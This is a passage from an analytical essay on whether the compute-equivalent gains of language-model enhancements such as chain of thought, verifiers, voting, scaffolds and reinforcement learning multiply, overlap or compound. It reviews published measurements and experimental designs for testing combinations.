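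Part of the difference probably arises because the largest PaLM model was undertrained. Every size was trained on 780 billion tokens, which is about 90 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 1.4 for the largest. Krajewski and colleagues take 20 as roughly the best ratio for a given amount of compute.

Undertraining the largest model makes the plain scaling curve too flat. If the curve is a straight line against log compute, this error raises every measured gain to a power. For example, if the true slope is twice the measured one, the correct gain is the square root of the measured gain. A measured gain of 9 should then be 3, and the product of two such gains should be 9 rather than 81. The same correction applies to the interaction ratio, so 0.25 becomes 0.5. An undertrained baseline therefore exaggerates both the gains and any departure from multiplication, but it doesn't make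 overlapping enhancements look as if they compound.

The tasks differed too, and the two explanations can't be separated with these data. AQuA, the one clearly mathematical task in the later set, would have been the best comparison with GSM8K, but its estimate is meaningless. The gain also depends on model size. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that arithmetic improved only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and Lanham and colleagues found little or no improvement below 13 billion on their tasks. An analyst who multiplies another gain by 9 for a small model may be counting an improvement that the model cannot get.

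### Results chosen to flatter

Researchers who introduce a technique have reasons to test it where it does well. Davidson and colleagues say these researchers are also more likely to compare it with a larger model if the comparison makes the technique look good. Those comparisons supply the data for calculating gains, so the highest published gains may partly reflect benchmarks on which extra compute helped little. Lifland and colleagues cite Minerva's result on MATH as a gain that is unrepresentative of other benchmarks.

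Multiplication makes this bias worse. If five published gains are each twice what the techniques would achieve on the analyst's own task, their product is 32 times too high. The bias can also look like overlap between techniques. Someone who takes each technique's isolated gain from the paper that introduced it, then measures the combination on an ordinary benchmark, will find an interaction ratio below 1 even if the gains multiply on that benchmark.

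### Carrying gains between benchmarks and models

A tenfold increase in compute raised PaLM's score by 4 points on MATH and 29 on GSM8K, so gains from the two benchmarks are not in interchangeable units. Multiplying the fine-tuning gain of 1,700 from MATH by the voting step of 2.7 from GSM8K gives about 4,600. On the fitted line for MATH, this predicts a score of 16% for the small Minerva with voting, which scored 25.4%. On the line for GSM8K, it predicts 110%.

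Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two inferences can each have good support while the chain that joins them has none. The chain holds only if the system, tasks, conditions and outcome match where one inference ends and the next begins, or if there is evidence that the differences don't matter. Two gains that are both labeled "mathematics" may not meet this condition.

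Using a gain measured on a different model also makes the interaction ratio unreliable. Lifland and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.7 for voting on GSM8K by comparing LaMDA, an older Google model, with PaLM. If 1.7 is taken as the isolated gain for Minerva's base model, the interaction ratio is 0.7 with the published voting step of 1.2 and 1.6 with the refitted step of 2.7. Correcting that one number turns apparent overlap into compounding, but neither ratio is sound, because LaMDA is a different model from the small PaLM.

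*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) also provides direct evidence that post-training helps different models with different problems. Duan evaluated eighteen post-training runs on two base models of 1.5 billion parameters, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Runs that started from the same base model largely improved the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation in which problems improved was only 0.25 between the two base models. Two enhancements may therefore fix separate problems in one model but many of the same problems in another, which would change their interaction ratio even if both isolated gains stayed the same.

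Some gains are similar across benchmarks. Epoch AI found a gain of roughly 10 for early reasoning models on three benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, MATH and a mock mathematics competition. Such agreement makes it safer to use a gain on a similar test, but it doesn't show how reasoning training combines with other enhancements.

Forecasts of overall AI progress often combine figures from separate sources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute for pre-training, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements provide a further threefold improvement. Multiplying the two gives more than thirtyfold growth a year, but this is right only if the threefold figure also holds for the models and tasks used to estimate the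 tenfold one.

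## Overlap: when the product is too high

Davidson and colleagues doubted the product because it grows so fast. Their figures for mathematics include 9 for chain of thought, 20 for Toolformer's tools, 26 for the verifier and 67 for fine-tuning on scientific papers, which multiply to about 310,000. If the gains multiplied, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model with all four enhancements would match a plain model trained with about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 4,500 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

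A total of 310,000 is not enough to show that the gains overlap. It is right only if all four gains are accurate, apply to this model and benchmark, stay the same at higher compute and do not depend on the other enhancements. If the total is absurd, at least one of these conditions fails, but it could be any of them. For example, if undertraining had made every plain scaling curve half as steep as it should be, the correct product would be only 560, even with no overlap. An enormous combined gain can also be true on a benchmark where plain models have almost stopped improving.

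The argument also doesn't help with small products. Gains of 4 and 5 have a product of 20, which looks reasonable even if the true combined gain is 5. To show overlap, we need either a reason why one enhancement would reduce the gain from the other, or a measurement of both together.

### Repairing the same failures

Three of the enhancements in the survey let a model look things up: Toolformer, WebGPT and memory retrieval. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer questions with a web browser. Memory retrieval fetches passages from a database that resemble the text the model is working on. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gains at above 20, about 13 and up to 43, respectively, each on a different benchmark. The product is about 11,000, which is too high if the enhancements supply the same missing fact, because the model needs to find it only once.

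The size of the error depends on which failures each tool fixes. The model in the earlier example scores 40%, and each 100-fold increase in compute adds 20 points to its score. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, it fails 30 because it lacks a fact and 30 because it makes arithmetic slips. A search tool fixes 20 of the first group and a calculator fixes 20 of the second, so each has a gain of 100. Together they raise the score to 80%, which is a gain of 10,000, so the product is right.

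The product is too high if a second search tool replaces the calculator and also repairs 20 of the 30 missing-fact failures. If it finds exactly the same facts as the first, the score stays at 60% and the combined gain is 100, so the interaction ratio is 0.01. If the two tools succeed independently, they repair 26.7 failures between them. The combined gain is about 460, and the ratio is still only 0.05.

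Duplication alone cannot push the ratio below 1 divided by the smaller isolated gain, because the combined gain is at least as large as the larger isolated gain as long as the second enhancement does no harm. A ratio below this limit means that the enhancements interfere with each other.

When two enhancements together add less than expected, scores alone can make it hard to tell whether they fix the same errors or whether few errors remain to be fixed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested majority voting over eight answers with four models that reason at length and four that do not. On 500 problems from MATH, voting added 3.5 percentage points for the models that do not reason at length and 1.1 for those that do. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 10 from voting without reasoning would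 shrink to about 2 with it.

But the reasoning models had far fewer errors left, and voting removed a quarter of them in both groups. If a plain model's failure rate falls by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute, voting gives the same compute-equivalent gain in both groups and there is no overlap. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the remaining errors for models with reasoning and 9% for models without it.

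Althoubi also looked for overlap in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical. For the smaller model on MATH, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This should weaken voting, which works best when wrong answers differ. However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average, so the shared errors mattered on fewer problems. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel.

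### Prompts that training makes redundant

The prompt "Let's think step by step" became well known because earlier models tended to answer straight away. Developers now train models on worked solutions, and many models write out their reasoning unasked. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how much the prompt still adds on GSM8K. They tested Llama-3.1, a general-purpose model, and Mathstral and Qwen2.5, which they class as specialised for reasoning. All three have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested the older kind of chain-of-thought prompt, which puts human-written solutions to other problems before the question.

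| Model | Question only | With "step by step" | Share of errors the phrase removed | Best score with human-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 67.3% | 81.4% | 43% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral | 83.8% | 86.1% | 14% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6% | 90.9% | 20% | 87.6% |

The phrase added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 for each of the other two models. Unlike voting in Althoubi's test, it also removed a smaller share of the other models' errors than of Llama's, so having fewer errors to fix doesn't explain the whole difference. This looks like real overlap between prompting and training, although the three models differ in other ways too.

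The human-written solutions helped Llama about as much as the phrase did, but lowered Mathstral's score by nearly ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think that such examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to copy their style and format. The conditional gain of the examples is then below 1. An analyst who took the examples' gain from a table for older models would predict that they improve Mathstral's score, when they lower it.

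For Llama, the gains from different prompts also seem to overlap. Pushkin and colleagues gave it solutions that it had generated itself using the phrase. With one to eight of these solutions, it scored between 81.1% and 82.0%, hardly better than with the phrase alone, but with sixteen it scored 84.4%.

The training gain can also include an improvement that another factor in the product counts. If researchers measure reasoning training against a model that isn't prompted to write out its steps, part of the gain comes from writing them out, which a prompt might have achieved without training. Multiplying by the gain from chain-of-thought prompting then counts that part twice. If they give the baseline a prompt that harms its performance, the training gain is too high even on its own.

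Training has not made these prompts useless on every task. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions at several levels. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent model, from 10.2% to 42.7%, but lowered Qwen2.5's score by 15.6 points. An analyst therefore can't assume that the conditional gain is 1 just because a model is new.

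Developers sometimes create this overlap deliberately. *SeRL* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to a problem, takes the most common one as correct and rewards the model for giving it. The aim is to make a single answer after training as good as a majority vote was before. To the extent that this works, multiplying the gain from training by the gain voting gave before training counts the benefit of voting twice.

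### Specialised scaffolds against simple ones

Training might absorb scaffolds too, as *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* suggested. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is relevant here. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Sceptics had asked whether METR's simple scaffolds held the models back, given how much work had gone into commercial ones.

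METR's ReAct agent takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Its Triframe agent adds copies of the model that advise on strategy, propose several actions and rate them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use much more elaborate prompts, and the two companies have optimised them for their own models. Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan.

Neither commercial scaffold made a statistically significant difference to the time horizon. METR resampled its results many times to estimate the noise. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. The token limit probably doesn't explain this, because raising it from 8 to 32 million for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

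This is good evidence against multiplying the gain of a simple scaffold by a further large factor for a specialised one, at least for these models and tasks. It is much weaker evidence that training has absorbed the gains from scaffolds, because every agent in the comparison had a scaffold. We therefore can't infer from the results how much a scaffold adds to a bare model, or whether that gain has shrunk. All four scaffolds also share the basic loop of acting and seeing the result, which could make their gains overlap for any model.

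The tasks may also have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage, because developers mostly use them with a person checking the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR adds that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model trained for that scaffold, might use it much better, but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon.

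### Sharing one inference budget

Combining enhancements to multiply their gains often multiplies their running costs too. If all 100 of the verifier's candidate answers include a chain of thought, the running cost could rise from 200 to 2,000 times that of a plain answer. A user who can afford only 200 times the plain cost can generate only ten such candidates.

Suppose the verifier's gain rises as a power of the number of candidates. Its gain of 26 with 100 candidates then falls to about 5 with ten. Chain of thought has a gain of 9, so the combined gain within the budget is about 46, while the product estimate is 234. The interaction ratio is 0.2, even though the gains would multiply exactly for a user who could run both in full.

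The limit may be on the length of the answer instead of the cost. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, the models had to answer in a structured data format within a limited number of tokens. With the reasoning prompt, 11 of 13 models gave fewer valid answers at the highest level, because the reasoning left fewer tokens for the answer. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, from 70.4% valid answers to 7.3%.

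Extra compute helps an enhancement only up to a point. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the accuracy gains from majority voting on modern models levelled off early and sometimes reversed with many samples, while compute use rose in proportion to the number of samples. An analyst who multiplies by a gain for voting should check how many samples that gain assumes, and whether the combined system's compute budget would cover them.

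### The base model as a ceiling

A verifier or a vote can only select an answer the model produces. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning has a similar limit. They studied training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones, a standard way to make reasoning models. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, which is the score repeated sampling would reach with a perfect checker.

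In tests of models with up to 32 billion parameters, the versions given this training did better than the base models when allowed a single attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version. The pattern was much the same on coding and visual problems.

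The crossing curves limit the interaction ratio, even without a fitted scaling curve. Let gR be the isolated gain from reinforcement learning at one attempt, and gS the isolated gain from 128 attempts with a perfect checker. At 128 attempts, the base model beats the trained model, so the combined gain must be below gS. The ratio is the combined gain divided by gR × gS, so it must be below 1/gR. If gR were 10, the ratio would be below 0.1. The only assumption is that the plain model's score keeps rising with compute.

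Yue and colleagues' explanation is that the training makes correct answers more frequent on problems the base model can already solve. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Repeated sampling helps on the same problems, because it turns an occasional correct answer into a success. Lucky guesses do not seem to account for the base model's successes. The researchers read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

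Later work has shown that this ceiling is not fixed.

- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on AIME the curves of a 7-billion-parameter model crossed at 64 attempts, but with 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On a set of logic puzzles, training expanded what both sizes could solve.
- *CurveRL* (2026) reports a training method that beat the base model at every number of attempts in 9 of 10 comparisons, while two other methods often fell behind it.
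- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also found improvements with both few and many attempts, where standard training was less stable at 256.

Where the trained model stays ahead, the combined gain exceeds gS and the ratio is above 1/gR. The ratio can still be well below 1, so these results rule out the most extreme overlap but don't show that the gains multiply. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, enabled a model to solve problems its base model could not.

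Programmers can often check a solution with tests, but many other tasks have no perfect checker. Taking a majority vote among a model's answers can't raise accuracy as far as a perfect checker could. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out. Althoubi cites its results for two models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where voting lowered the expected accuracy on 57% and 66% of the problems. Adding samples to an already enhanced model could therefore lower its accuracy on those problems, even if voting helped on an easier benchmark.

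### Removing parts from a small language model

Gundlach and colleagues compared the product of individual gains with the measured combined gain under controlled conditions, but they studied components of pre-training, so their result applies to prompts and scaffolds only by analogy. It is still useful because they trained the models themselves and could remove components individually and together.

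They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one component at a time, retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A modern activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a modern way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

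When tested as a whole, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older architecture. Multiplying the gains from each component and the gain from moving to an early transformer had predicted a factor of 21.7. The measured gain was therefore 0.36 times the product. Individual training curves give a gain of 5.9 instead of 7.9, which is 0.27 times the product.

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four components that distinguish the modern transformer from the early one. Together they gave a gain of 1.33, while the product of their separate gains is 3.55. Dividing the full product of 21.7 by 3.55 implies a gain of about 6.1 for the move from the LSTM to the early transformer. Multiplying 6.1 by 1.33 gives 8.1, close to the measured total of 7.9. The ratios of 0.36 and 0.37 are therefore largely the same finding, so Gundlach and colleagues' experiment does not provide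 two independent cases of a product that is too high.

It is also doubtful that the components duplicate each other. These are ablation results, so the shortfall may only mean that old parts fit badly into a modern model. Except for the learning rate, the old parts were also tested with the modern model's settings, which may have disadvantaged them further. The figure of 0.36 is therefore not strictly an interaction ratio, and an analyst cannot use it to measure how much two prompts overlap.

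The result also changes with scale, because transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. The gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer grows from 7.9 at a prediction error of 5.3 to 29 at an error of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach, and to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The four later components contribute little to this growth, because the early and modern transformers improve at almost the same rate.

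| Where the gap is measured | Measured gain over the LSTM | Measured gain divided by 21.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of 5.3 | 7.9 | 0.36 |
| Prediction error of 4.4 | 29 | 1.3 |
| Compute levels of 2017 | about 77 | 3.5 |

The product from the smallest scale, 21.7, is nearly three times the true figure at that scale but less than a third of the true figure at 2017 compute. An analyst who tested the combination only at the smallest scale would have found a ratio of 0.36, and applying it as a discount to larger models would have made the estimate worse.

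The figures for larger scales are less certain, because the models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM, including some innovations they did not test. When they changed the difference between the two architectures' rates of improvement by 25% in either direction, holding the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

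## Compounding: when the product is too low

When two enhancements compound, each gives a larger gain with the other in place than alone. An analyst who looks only at isolated gains may leave out an important enhancement because it did nothing when researchers tested it alone.

### Enhancements that need each other

Suppose a model never calls a calculator unless it is trained to. The calculator and the training then help only when combined, so each has an isolated gain of 1, and the product of their gains is 1. If the two together have a gain of 5, the interaction ratio is 5. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem with Toolformer by treating the tools and the fine-tuning as one enhancement, but it isn't always obvious which parts to group this way.

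Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, found a similar dependence between training and scaffolding. They gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that could write and run Python programs. They trained the model on its own correct solutions and had another AI model search for a better scaffold by rewriting its code. The model scored 0.42% with search alone, 15.42% with training on the original scaffold, and 24.79% with alternating short rounds of training and search.

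Search alone failed because 96% of the untrained model's responses hit the length limit, and none of the new scaffolds could prevent this. After one short round of training, the same kind of search raised the share of responses with a final answer by 3.5 percentage points. Without training, it had raised that share by only 0.6 points, using ten times as many trial runs.

Together, training and search added about 9 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This makes the product too low if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If scores instead follow an S-shaped curve, which is still steepening at such low scores, the same results could mean no compounding. The test also had only 60 problems, and Kim and colleagues reported each run's best test score, which inflates all three figures.

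The schedule also changed the result. When Kim and colleagues finished all the training before they searched for a scaffold, the score was 15.63%, only 0.21 points above training alone. They attribute this to long training, which adapts the model to the scaffold it trains with and leaves it poorly suited to a new one. The same two techniques can therefore have a conditional gain close to 1 or well above it, depending on how a developer combines them.

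### Searching for prompts during training

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with a search for better system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each problem. During training, the model tries each problem under several prompts. A fixed copy of the model then reviews the attempts made with the best prompt and revises that prompt. In one test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered questions using a search engine. It scored 34.0% with the prompt search alone, 44.2% with reinforcement learning alone and 48.6% with both.

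The researchers call the two methods "deeply synergistic" because the combination beat either one alone. Overlapping enhancements can also do this, as long as each still adds something. The prompt search added 4.4 points to the trained model. Assuming a straight-line curve, the gains compound if the search added less than 4.4 points to the untrained model and overlap if it added more. It would have added exactly 4.4 points if the untrained model's starting score were 29.6%. The test had only 64 questions, so 4.4 points is about three questions.

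The mathematics experiments used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Adding prompt search to reinforcement learning raised the score from 56.3% to 60.6% on AIME 2025, and from 38.8% to 45.1% on BeyondAIME, a harder set. But prompt search alone beat reinforcement learning alone on both, so on AIME 2025 reinforcement learning added less than 4.3 points once the model had good prompts. Doing both at once beat searching for prompts first and training afterwards, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about schedules.

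*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) cites earlier work that combined prompt search with offline reinforcement learning, which uses data collected beforehand. The paper extends online training, in which the model learns from new attempts, to programs that call a model in several steps.

### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability matter more on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has to get every step right, and each step succeeds with the same probability whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing is then that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

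| Success per step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% |

Suppose two enhancements each halve the failure rate per step. Either one raises the success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.90, and both together raise it to 0.95. On the ten-step task, one enhancement adds 24 percentage points to the success rate and both add 49, so the gains are roughly additive. On the twenty-step task, one adds 11 points and both add 35.

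That looks like compounding, but the effect can disappear when an analyst converts the scores into compute. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute also halves the failure rate per step. Each enhancement then has a gain of 10 and the two together have a gain of 100, however long the task is, because the plain models' scores rise along the same steep curve. An analyst who drew a straight line through the scores of the first two plain models on the twenty-step task would get a combined gain of about 1,400, and so an interaction ratio of 14 instead of the correct value of 1.

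Reliability can also make another enhancement more useful by helping the agent reach the step where it needs that enhancement. Suppose an agent needs a debugging tool only for the last of ten steps. With a success rate of 0.80 per step, it reaches the last step 13% of the time, compared with 63% at a rate of 0.95. The tool then produces nearly five times as many extra successes for the more reliable agent. Testing the tool only on the less reliable agent would therefore undervalue it.

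### Better candidates for a selector

A verifier needs good candidates to choose from. If each of k candidates is independently right with probability p, a perfect verifier will find a right one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Measured in percentage points, a verifier and fine-tuning can compound on a hard task and overlap on an easier one. On a hard task where p is 1%, a verifier with ten candidates raises the success rate to about 10%. Fine-tuning that raises p to 5% adds only 4 points by itself, but with the verifier it raises the success rate to 40%. On an easier task where p is 40%, the verifier alone raises the success rate to 99%, so fine-tuning can add at most about 1 point.

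Fine-tuning can even turn a majority vote from harmful to helpful. If a model has a 45% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, a vote among 11 independent answers lowers its accuracy to 37%. If fine-tuning raises that chance to 55%, the same vote raises accuracy to 63%.

Two parts of the LATS agent seem to depend on each other in this way. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, tested the agent with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions. As LATS searches its tree of possible actions, the model rates each branch so that the search can continue from the most promising ones. All the versions below could make up to 50 attempts at each question.

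| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| ReAct, best of many separate attempts | 38% |
| LATS without the model's ratings | 37% |
| LATS with the ratings and a simpler search | 42% |
| Full LATS | 61% |

The full search without ratings did no better than separate attempts, and the ratings with a simpler search added 4 points. Using both added 23 points. This isn't a clean test, because the simpler search is still a search, and the LATS versions also have the model reflect on its failed attempts. But removing that reflection from full LATS lowers the score by only 5 points, so reflection is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

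Reflection and search overlap in LATS. Reflection is the main addition in Reflexion, an agent that scored 51% where ReAct scored 32%, but it added only 5 points to LATS's score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reflection and search improve answers to some of the same kinds of questions. A single agent can therefore contain one pair of parts that compounds and another that overlaps.

### More progress per attempt, and more attempts

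Enhancements may also compound when one makes an agent's effort more productive and the other makes the agent try for longer. Tests from June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 give an example. The agent had to learn the preferences of a hidden judge. It wrote instructions for a smaller model, which wrote poems for the judge to score. The agent could request a limited number of scores before submitting its final instructions.

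One enhancement was a prompt that told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and advised it to keep looking for different ideas. The other was a handoff scaffold. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with its predecessor's summary and all the saved results. Together, the two enhancements roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

The prompt made each of the judge's scores more useful to the agent but didn't make the agent request more of them. With the largest budget, the handoff made the agent continue for longer. If one enhancement doubles the progress per score and the other doubles the number of scores, total progress is four times as large, while adding the two improvements would give three times. Real agents will fall short of the fourfold gain if progress slows as they go on.

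The handoff also helped without the prompt, but the scaffolds seemed to have a larger effect when the agent had the prompt. Simply forcing the agent to use more of its budget worked poorly. When it had to spend 95% of the budget before the final evaluation, it used up the rest by having the judge score large batches of poems from instructions it had already tried.

These results do not give an interaction ratio, because the tests had no scaling curve for plain models. Part of the improvement came from extra inference. In a test with a smaller budget, a version of the handoff used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt alone.

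### LATS and ReAct on HotpotQA

In Lifland and colleagues' figures for LATS and ReAct, the combined gain was 1,848, while multiplying the separate gains gave an estimate of 1,600. This looked like rare evidence that gains can multiply or even compound slightly, but they cautioned that it was only one data point and that they might have misread the results.

All these estimates come from a line drawn through two models' scores. *FireAct* (2023), a study of fine-tuning agents, reported that with a plain prompt GPT-4 scored 37.2% on HotpotQA and GPT-3.5 scored 22.4%. Lifland and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute, so about 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase. ReAct added 9 points and LATS added 39, for a total of 48, while the combination added 49. The difference between 1,600 and 1,848 therefore comes from one percentage point, or one of the 100 questions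 that Zhou and colleagues used. The standard error of a 71% score on 100 questions is about 4.5 points, which on this line corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute in either direction.

The slope is also uncertain. *FireAct* gives standard errors of about 2 points for each of the two plain scores. If those errors are independent, changing the slope by one standard error moves the combined gain from 1,848 to either about 600 or about 12,600. The gain from ReAct also seems to depend on the model, since it added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score but only about 5 to GPT-4's.

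Davidson and colleagues got their own figure of 400 for LATS by comparing it with ReAct, a gain of 71 − 32 = 39 points. If Lifland and colleagues had used that figure, the agreement would hold by construction. But they appear to have calculated their 39 points differently, so the match is a coincidence. Their figures all fit a baseline of about 22%: 51 − 22 = 29 for Reflexion, 61 − 22 = 39 for LATS and 71 − 22 = 49 for the combination.

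The comparison fails for a different reason: it doesn't test whether the gains from LATS and ReAct multiply. The LATS agent that scored 61% already used ReAct as its base prompt, so 400 is not the gain from LATS without ReAct. The version that scored 71% tries chain of thought first and switches to ReAct if that fails, so its extra ten points come from adding chain of thought.

Lifland and colleagues also combined scores from two experiments with different baselines. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 32% with a plain prompt, and ReAct scored no higher. With that baseline, the gains are 1 for ReAct, about 86 for LATS and about 400 for the combination. The calculated interaction ratio rises from about 1.15 to 4.6, although neither figure is a real interaction ratio.

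### Reasoning models

Longer reasoning should be worth more to a model that has had reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated a combined gain of roughly 10 from the training and the additional tokens. To separate the two, it assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without "extended thinking" measured the effect of the training, and the further improvement from turning on extended thinking measured the effect of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, so if the combined gain is 10, each step has a gain of about 3.2. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for the combined gain is 1 to 100.

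Even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the improvement attributed to training comes from longer answers. A stricter method compares the models at the same length by extending the trend between 3.7 Sonnet's scores and its token counts back to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Only the difference in scores at that length is attributed to training. Applied to Epoch AI's data, this method attributes most of the improvement to longer reasoning.

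| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the even split, because they divide points on a test, while Epoch AI divided compute-equivalent gains.

Both methods credit training first and longer reasoning second. The opposite order would start by making 3.5 Sonnet reason for as long as 3.7 Sonnet does with extended thinking, up to 30 times its usual length. If the older model couldn't use the extra tokens, longer reasoning would add nothing, and training would get credit for all 34 points on MATH. Changing the order would then cut longer reasoning's share from 82% to zero. In that case, the 28 points credited to longer reasoning don't belong to either enhancement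 alone, because they appear only when a model has both the training and the tokens.

Nobody can calculate the interaction ratio without the same missing measurement. If longer reasoning had a gain of 1 without the training, the product of the isolated gains would be 3.2 and the ratio about 3. If it had a gain of 3.2 without the training, the ratio would be 1. The actual ratio may be between 1 and 3, because models without reasoning training can make some use of more tokens when a user asks for a chain of thought.

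Reinforcement learning overlapped with repeated attempts in the tests by Yue and colleagues, but it probably compounds with longer attempts, because it teaches the model how to use them. An analyst therefore needs separate gains for repeated attempts and longer attempts, rather than one gain for "more inference". The gain of roughly 10 for reasoning models already includes longer reasoning, so multiplying it by a separate gain for extended thinking would count the same improvement twice.

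## Experiments that measure combinations directly

Testing whether two gains multiply requires scores for the plain model, the model with each enhancement alone and the model with both. Studies of enhanced systems often leave out one of these four scores, usually the one for the later enhancement without the earlier one.

### Adding, removing and crossing

A sequential design starts with the plain model and adds enhancements one after another. A removal design, or ablation, starts with the full set and takes enhancements away. A factorial design tests every combination.

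| Design | Conditions for k enhancements | Conditions for six | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | k + 1 | 7 | Each enhancement's effect, given those added before it |
| Removal | k + 1 | 7 | Each enhancement's effect, given all the others |
| Factorial | 2^k | 64 | Every isolated and conditional effect, and every interaction |

Researchers who study psychological therapy face the same choice. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a well-known trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Some patients only scheduled more activities, others also learned to challenge negative thoughts, and a third group had the whole therapy. The three groups improved about equally, and some observers concluded that scheduling activities was enough. But the trial covered only three of the eight possible combinations,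 all of which included scheduling activities, so it couldn't show what the other parts would have achieved without it.

Removal tests can be misleading when one enhancement can substitute for another. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests that removed some of the agents' tools. Scores fell only slightly, because the agents generally found simple workarounds. If two tools can replace each other, removing either one lowers scores only slightly, even if an agent with neither would do badly. The agents also used more tokens without their Python and command-line tools, so a tight token limit might have made the loss larger.

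With only two enhancements, researchers can test all four combinations by running the full system, removing each enhancement in turn, and adding a plain baseline with neither. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) comes close to this with two modules of an agent for security exercises. Removing either module made the agent clearly worse overall, and on some exercises the agent with a single module did worse than a simpler baseline agent.

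An experiment can check the product for a whole set of enhancements without a full factorial design. It needs only the plain model, each enhancement alone and the full set, which makes eight conditions for six enhancements. If the product is wrong, this test can't show which enhancements interact.

### Calculating an interaction

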